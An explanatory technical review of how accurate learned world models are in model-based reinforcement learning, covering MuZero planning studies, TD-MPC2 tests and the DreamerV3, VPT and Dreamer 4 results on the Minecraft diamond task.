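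Many unlikely sequences are bad play, and errors about them may not matter much. A more relevant test is whether a model can evaluate the better policy that the same agent will have later. If the model gives that policy too low a value, searching deeper in the model won't find it. Models from early in training made large errors about later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for differences between policies to affect the score. With 50-step rollouts, the errors were much larger in all three environments and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced.

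### Searching with and without the policy network

Jinke He and colleagues tested how much errors in MuZero's learned model hurt planning. They ran Monte Carlo tree search with the learned model and with the true one, and either kept the policy network's prior or gave every action the same prior. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model.

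| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout length in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Planning horizon in this test | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| Learned model, equal priors | Some success, but far below the true model | Failed | Failed |
| Learned model, policy network's prior | Better than the policy alone, but gained much less than with the true model | Better than the policy alone, but gained much less than with the true model | No better than the policy alone |

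In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the policy network's prior did more harm with the learned model than with the true one, and extra simulations didn't quickly make up for it. With a perfect model, the prior mainly saves time by directing the search to promising actions. With a learned model, it also keeps the search close to actions the agent often takes, where the model has more data and smaller errors. Early in Cart Pole training, He and colleagues confirmed that the prior kept the search's visit counts closer to the policy network and reduced the value errors of simulated trajectories.

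MuZero's selection formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a state has two actions. The policy network gives one a prior of 99%, and its average value in the search is 0.5. The other has a prior of 1%, and the search hasn't tried it. Without rescaling or added noise, the untried action's score after 50 simulations is only about 0.01 × 1.25 × √50 = 0.09, far below 0.5. The search would need roughly 1,600 simulations to try it once. If the model wrongly predicts a huge reward for that action, a 50-simulation search never reaches the wrong prediction.

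The same search would also miss the action if it really were excellent, which limits how far a single search can improve the policy. A better but very different policy consists of actions that the search seldom tries and the model predicts badly, so the agent first has to collect real data about behaviour closer to its current policy. This also explains why using search to collect data was so valuable in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments.

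He et al. speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and less by supporting planning. This probably understates the role of planning, since full search produced much better policy targets than one-step search in experiments by Hamrick et al.

The planning test is also harder on the model than MuZero's normal search. It runs a model trained on ten-step rollouts for up to 128 steps, while MuZero can stop after a few steps and use its value network. In Breakout, the complete MuZero agent played substantially better than its policy network throughout training, but search without a value network never did. Much of the benefit of search in Breakout therefore probably comes from the value network.

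### What the latent states look like

Researchers can plot MuZero's latent states or train a decoder to turn them into images. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's state is its position and velocity. The agent's latent state had four numbers, which they projected into three dimensions.

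The plot showed a recognisable but bent and stretched version of the real state space. States with similar values were close together, even where the real states looked quite different. Two states with almost the same position and velocity can also have very different values, if the car has enough speed to reach the top in one but has to roll back in the other. MuZero separated such states after training only on rewards and on targets derived from them.

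The plots also showed a mismatch between MuZero's encoder and its dynamics function. de Vries and colleagues took a successful run and encoded each real observation, which gave one path through the latent space. They then encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function to predict the rest. This second path went through a completely different region. The prediction function could still give the right values in both regions, but it has to learn each region separately, so what it learns from real observations may not carry over to imagined states.

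de Vries and colleagues tried to bring the two paths together with either a consistency loss, similar to the one EfficientZero later used, or a decoder. Both sped up learning in MountainCar, where rewards are rare, but neither helped in Cart Pole, where the agent earns a reward at every step. They also tested how long agents could act without seeing the environment. All the MountainCar agents still succeeded when they received an observation only every ten steps, even though their models had trained on three-step rollouts. One agent with the consistency loss still succeeded with an observation every 200 steps, but this result comes from a single run.

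In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues decoded latent states in larger games: 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for several imagined moves but were blurry by the twentieth. Predictions got worse sooner in the Atari games, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. Errors accumulated in these Atari agents even though they had trained with a consistency loss like EfficientZero's.

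Guei and colleagues also examined a search tree in Gomoku. Some branches contained illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded boards in those branches were blurry. Other branches continued after one player had won, but these did little harm because the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

### Why inaccurate models can still play well

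A search averages many value estimates, which can cancel out some of the model's errors. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that single values became less accurate as the model looked further ahead, but the average of 15 or 30 successive values was much more accurate because some estimates were too high and others too low. Averaging made no difference in Pong, where the errors were apparently mostly in the same direction.

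The benefit of larger searches also varied by game. In the board games, agents trained with 16 simulations per move kept improving as the number of simulations increased. Scores in Pong stayed the same because the agent had already mastered the game. Performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once searches reached thousands of simulations, which Guei and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors.

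These results help reconcile He and colleagues' findings with MuZero's strength in Go. A Go board is a simple grid on which each move changes little, so its dynamics are easier to learn from observations than those of an Atari screen. Scale may matter too. Schrittwieser and colleagues used a thousand chips for self-play, while He and colleagues trained each Cart Pole agent in about three hours on eight processors. The Go test kept the policy and value networks, which He and colleagues removed in their hardest tests. It also measured only playing strength, so it couldn't reveal the model's errors on moves the search never considered.

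The conclusions of He and colleagues apply most directly to standard MuZero in small, deterministic environments. They note that agents with additional losses, such as EfficientZero, may behave differently, and they expect such losses to help models generalise when data are scarce. Guei and colleagues' results only partly support this. In Breakout, the consistency loss made the decoded images much clearer, but changing the weights of the consistency and decoder losses had no clear effect on scores. Neither Guei and colleagues nor de Vries and colleagues tested whether the consistency loss helps a model evaluate unfamiliar policies.

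### Recent tests of TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 has a consistency loss and plans before every action, but its policy network doesn't learn from the planner. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the policy network with the planner during training. The policy network did about as well as the planner at making a simulated walker run, but far worse at making a humanoid or a dog run. Training the policy to imitate the planner narrowed the gap and also improved the planner. Planning before each action can therefore help a lot, especially if the policy hasn't already learned from the planner. MuZero's policy learns from search throughout training, which may be why removing the search afterwards reduces performance so little in most games.

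Planning also improves TD-MPC2's training data. Spieler and Behnke used a stronger agent's actions on the dog-running task to test TD-MPC2's value estimates. A version trained without planning greatly underestimated the returns and predicted almost the same value for every episode, apparently because its training data contained no behaviour that good. The version trained with planning made much smaller errors, although it still underestimated the best episodes. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) instead reports persistent value overestimation on complex locomotion tasks and proposes constraining the policy. Like MuZero's prior, such a constraint can keep the agent closer to actions that its data cover.

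Two papers from 2026 tested the accuracy of TD-MPC2's model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared the latent states a model predicts with those its encoder produces from the real observations. A score of 100% is a perfect match, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. On a cart-pole task, TD-MPC2 scored 97% after ten steps when it received the exact physical state, but only 30% when it received images. The image-based agent still solved the task.

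They then froze TD-MPC2's dynamics network, removed its reward, value and policy networks, and planned with the dynamics alone. Agents with accurate dynamics did as well as before, but the image-based agents failed to swing up a pendulum or a cart-pole. The removed networks had evidently been compensating for inaccurate dynamics, much as MuZero's value network seems to do in Breakout.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also found no correlation between reward and model accuracy after 30 steps in a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks. TD-MPC2 trains its model on three-step rollouts and plans over a similarly short horizon, so errors that appear only after 30 steps should have little effect on its actions.

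*Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five released versions of TD-MPC2, with 1 million to 317 million parameters, on the cheetah-running task. Versions with larger errors in predicted latent states over five steps tended to earn lower returns (a rank correlation of −0.90). The usual measure of reward-prediction error was small for every version and didn't rank them correctly. But the comparison is between agents that all did badly, since even the best version earned only 91.5 points out of a possible 1,000. The largest version earned 0.9 points, yet the same network planned well on other tasks, where its latent errors were also low.

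Accurate latent predictions are not sufficient for good planning. *VPFlow* (2026) compared two ways of training a model to reach goals from recorded data. The version trained to predict the next latent state had a smaller prediction error than the version trained to predict value, but it planned worse. On one image-based task, the latent-prediction version's encoder had made the latent states trivial to predict, and the agent never reached the goal. The model had none of the usual safeguards against such a collapse, so this is evidence only against using latent prediction alone. TD-MPC2 combines it with value prediction.

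## What did better models achieve in Minecraft?

In Minecraft, the player explores a 3D world made of blocks, gathers materials and turns them into tools. Researchers have long used the task of obtaining a diamond to test whether an agent can learn a long chain of dependent steps. Diamonds lie deep underground, and the player needs an iron pickaxe to collect one. Making that pickaxe requires iron, and the player needs a stone pickaxe to mine the iron and a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone.

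### The diamond task

The task has twelve milestones. Five are made of wood (a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe), three of stone (cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace) and three of iron (ore, an ingot and a pickaxe), and the last is a diamond. In the version that Hafner and colleagues built for DreamerV3, the agent earns a reward of 1 for the first copy of each item in an episode and nothing for further copies. But a furnace takes eight pieces of cobblestone and an iron pickaxe takes three ingots, so the agent has to keep collecting materials that no longer earn a reward.

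Each episode takes place in a newly generated world, so a memorised route is useless. An episode ends when the player dies or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes at 20 steps per second). Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. International competitions in 2019, 2020 and 2021 provided recordings of human play. Before DreamerV3, successful approaches relied either on such recordings or on a curriculum that adjusted the training tasks to the agent's progress.

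### DreamerV3 finds diamonds from scratch

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 ten times with its default settings. Each run lasted 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, and took about nine days on one GPU. DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in every run. It generated about 480 imagined steps for each real one, so its policy learned from roughly 48 billion imagined steps per run, equivalent to 76 years of play.

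At the end of training, however, the agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Every run could still find one because each had at least 2,777 episodes, enough to yield about eleven diamonds at a constant success rate of 0.4%.

DreamerV3's average return was 9.1 out of 12, so a typical episode got about as far as the furnace. After the same number of steps, three model-free agents averaged 7.1 (IMPALA), 6.3 (Rainbow) and 5.1 (PPO). Hafner and colleagues had tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft. Some of the model-free agents reached the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

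All four agents played a simplified version of the game. They could craft an item with a single action, whereas a human player opens a menu and moves items around with the mouse. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, using a setting from earlier work. A player normally holds a button down until the block breaks, which is hard for a policy that samples a new action at every step. If a block took 60 steps to break and the policy kept pressing with 95% probability at each step, only about 5% of attempts would succeed. The agents received a 64 by 64 pixel image, their levels of health, hunger and breath, and exact counts of everything in their inventory.

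### VPT learns from human players

OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining, 2022) used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls but relied heavily on human play. Contractors recorded about 2,500 hours of their games and the actions they took. A network trained on these recordings inferred the actions in 270,000 hours of online videos, and a policy learned to imitate those actions. The policy was then trained with reinforcement learning for 194,000 hours in the real game.

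OpenAI reports that after this practice, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of 10-minute episodes. The pickaxe requires three diamonds, so VPT got further than DreamerV3 in shorter episodes. But Hafner and colleagues put VPT's training at 720 GPUs for nine days, roughly 700 times as many GPU-days as one DreamerV3 run.

OpenAI also trained an agent using reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. It never learned to collect logs, while PPO averaged about five milestones in DreamerV3's simplified environment. Easier controls probably explain much of this difference, so DreamerV3's success from scratch doesn't show that it could have learned with VPT's controls. The best evidence for DreamerV3's world model is the comparison with IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO under the same conditions.

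### How Dreamer 4 learns without playing

DreamerV3 and the final version of VPT both practised in the real game, which would be risky for a half-trained robot. In September 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, which learned only from the VPT contractors' recordings. It entered the real game only for evaluation. Training has four steps:

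1. *Compress the video.* A network called a tokenizer turns each frame from about 691,000 colour values into 8,192 numbers. During training it has to reconstruct whole frames with up to 90% of the image patches hidden.
2. *Learn the dynamics.* A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters learns to predict the next compressed frame from the actions and up to 192 frames of context, or 9.6 seconds.
3. *Learn to imitate.* The transformer receives an extra input that specifies one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log. It learns to predict the players' actions and whether they completed the task.
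4. *Practise in imagination.* The transformer stops changing. A small policy network continues to learn from rollouts that start in recorded situations, and a value network estimates the rewards beyond the end of each rollout.

In the third step, the model can't use the task input to predict frames. Otherwise, it might learn that diamonds appear whenever the task is to find them, since players given that task often find them.

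Like DIAMOND, Dreamer 4 generates frames by removing noise. Its training method, *shortcut forcing*, mixes each compressed frame with noise:

noisy frame = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × clean frame

Each frame in a sequence gets its own τ between 0 and 1, so the model learns both to remove noise and to work with imperfect context. An ordinary diffusion model may need 64 small denoising steps per frame. Dreamer 4 also receives the desired step size as an input and learns to take one large step that ends where two smaller ones would.

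Suppose one of the numbers in a noisy frame is 0.2. The model takes two steps of size 0.25, with slopes of 0.8 and 0.4, which move the number to 0.4 and then to 0.5. The target slope for a single step of size 0.5 is the average of the two slopes, 0.6, which takes the number to the same value (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5). By repeatedly combining small steps like this, the model learns to generate a frame in only four passes.

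Small errors could still accumulate from frame to frame. To limit this, the network predicts the clean frame directly instead of the direction from the noise to the frame. It also adds a little noise to earlier frames during generation, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

The policy's loss in the last step is

L = ½ mean₋[ln π(a | s)] − ½ mean₊[ln π(a | s)] + 0.3 mean[KL(π ‖ π₀)]

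The average marked + covers imagined states where the return was at least as high as the value network's estimate, and the one marked − covers the rest. Training makes the actions taken in the + states more likely and those taken in the − states less likely. A return that beats the estimate by 0.01 counts as much as one that beats it by 5, so Dreamer 4 doesn't need to scale returns as DreamerV3 does. The last term penalises the policy π for moving away from π₀, a frozen copy of the imitation policy. This keeps π closer to the behaviour in the recordings, where the model's predictions are likely to be more accurate.

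### Success rates by item

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested each agent in 1,000 real 60-minute episodes, each starting with an empty inventory. The VPT agent in this comparison learned by imitation alone. The "imitation from scratch" agent had no pretraining, and the Gemma 3 agent started from a language model that can also process images.

| Item | VPT, imitation only | Imitation from scratch | Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before imagination | Dreamer 4 |
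|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stick | 52.6% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

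Practice in imagination made little difference to the early items, which the imitation policy already obtained almost every time. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Only seven episodes produced a diamond, all of them by the agent that practised. If practice had made no difference, the chance of that happening would be less than 1%.

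The world model helped even before the agent practiced in imagination. An agent trained by imitation from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, compared with 16.9% for one that started from the world model. Practice in imagination then raised the rate to 29.0%, so more than half of the total gain came before it. As with MR.Q on Atari, much of the benefit of learning a model seems to come from better features. However, the world model had trained on all the recordings, while the agent that started from scratch used only the parts relevant to the tasks.

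Dreamer 4 also had help with planning. During evaluation, it followed a fixed list of 25 subtasks that people had chosen in advance, beginning with mining 10 logs and making 20 planks. A version that had not been trained in imagination made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with task inputs but only 0.1% without them, so choosing the next subtask was a large part of the problem.

VPT had no task list, which complicates comparing it with Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 did far better with about a hundredth of the data, but the world model wasn't the only reason. An agent that imitated the contractors, without a world model or task inputs, made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of episodes, while VPT never made one. VPT occasionally got iron through lucky events such as finding a chest.

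Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in only about 2.4% of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe, so the final search underground is evidently still very hard for it.

### How accurate is Dreamer 4's model?

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested the model separately from the agent by having a person try to complete 16 tasks inside it with a mouse and keyboard, including building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace. They repeated the test with earlier Minecraft models and measured how many frames per second each could generate on one H100 graphics card. The real game runs at 20 frames per second.

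| Model | Context | Frames per second | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | 0.8 s | 2 | Too slow to test |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 44 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, small | 1.6 s | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, large | 1.6 s | About 5 (estimate) | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 21 | 14 of 16 |

When a player placed a few blocks, the large Oasis model tended to add whole structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's model put the blocks where the player placed them. But it has no information from more than 9.6 seconds earlier, and inventory items sometimes became unclear or changed into other items. These are serious weaknesses for a task that takes 20 minutes and depends on counting materials.

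The ablations show where the speed and image quality came from. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained each version for 48 hours and compared its videos with real ones using the Fréchet Video Distance, on which lower is better. The rows with a plus sign add one change after another:

| Version | Frames per second | Distance from real video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion, 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
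| Ordinary diffusion, 4 passes | 9.1 | 875 |
| + shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| + predicting clean frames | 9.1 | 326 |
| + measuring the loss on clean frames | 9.1 | 151 |
| + less weight on very noisy frames | 9.1 | 102 |
| Complete model | 21.4 | 57 |

Shortcut training recovered most of the quality lost by using fewer passes. Predicting clean frames helped only when the loss also measured errors in those frames. Most of the later speedup came from changes to the transformer, such as comparing different moments in time in only one of every four layers.

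Another experiment tested how many recorded actions the model needs. The model trained on all 2,541 hours of video but was given the actions for only some of those hours. Its scores were scaled so that a model trained without actions would get 0% and one trained with all of them would get 100%. With 10 hours of actions, it scored 53% for pixel accuracy and 75% for structural similarity. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%.

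The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to places it had seen only in videos without actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap provided actions for the Overworld, the dimension where players begin, but not for the Nether or the End, which have different blocks and landscapes. In those two dimensions, the model reached 76% on pixel accuracy and 80% on structural similarity. It still needed videos of them, because a model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions for the Nether.

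If this holds beyond Minecraft, a robot's world model could learn mostly from ordinary videos, which don't record actions. But these tests measured only video prediction, and the agent that found diamonds had learned from recordings that included all the actions.

### What do the two diamond results show together?

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in the real game | 1,400 hours | None |
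| Human recordings | None | 2,500 hours |
| Input | Small image, inventory, health | Large image only |
| Controls | Simplified crafting and block breaking | Ordinary mouse and keyboard |
| Guidance | Reward for each milestone | Rewards for 20 tasks and a list of subtasks |
| Model size | 200 million parameters | 2 billion parameters |
| Episode length | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

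The two agents' setups differ too much for their diamond rates to show which agent is better. The rates do show that learning in imagination can work on a long task in two very different situations. Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 couldn't correct its model with new experience, so its improvement from 16.9% to 29.0% on the iron pickaxe is stronger evidence that its model was accurate enough to train in.

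On Atari, most policies trained from scratch in frozen models did badly in the real games. Dreamer 4's policy had two advantages over them. It began by imitating people, and training penalized it for changing too much. So its success doesn't show that an untrained policy could learn Minecraft inside the model.

The experiments also don't show how much the model's accuracy contributed to the agent's results. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap did not train agents in the earlier Minecraft models or in the weaker versions of their own model from the ablations. Training agents in those models would show whether better video predictions also lead to more iron pickaxes and diamonds.

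### Reimplementations and newer work

Several groups have rebuilt parts of Dreamer 4, whose code was not available, according to the developer's account in *Building World Model from Scratch*. The most detailed reconstruction is OpenDreamer, which Diego Martì Monso, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu released in July 2026. It includes the tokenizer, a dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters and the code to train them, but not yet the imitation or reinforcement learning. *OpenDreamer* (2026), an article by the software company Noqta, reports that LaProp, the optimiser DreamerV3 uses, caused random spikes in the project's training loss, and that comparing it with a more stable alternative took about 400 GPU-hours.

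*Dreamer-MC* provides a trained Minecraft model of similar size, also without an agent. *Dreamer 4 in PyTorch* applies the design to simulated robots and is not a complete reproduction. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* covers every stage, but on the simple task of catching a ball in a cup. None of these projects has reproduced the diamond result.

Other work extends what the models can represent. *Solaris* (2026) models Minecraft with several players, and a paper from November 2026 addresses short memory. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) shows that when an agent returns to its starting point in a maze, DreamerV3's model may predict something different from what was there before. The paper's method keeps training the world model and the policy during each test episode, so the network's weights can store the layout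 of that maze.

In the largest 2D maze tested, the method raised DreamerV3's score from 46 to 185, close to a human player's 201. It also raised the score of R2I, a world model designed for longer memory, from 172 to 244. Burchi and colleagues did not test the method in Minecraft, where the agent would also have to remember a much larger world.

The most successful recent Minecraft agents work differently. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four AI agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. They had iron tools after 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their players through Mineflayer, a library of ready-made commands for Minecraft bots, so they didn't have to learn mouse movements from images. They played a single world on Easy difficulty and died 605 times.
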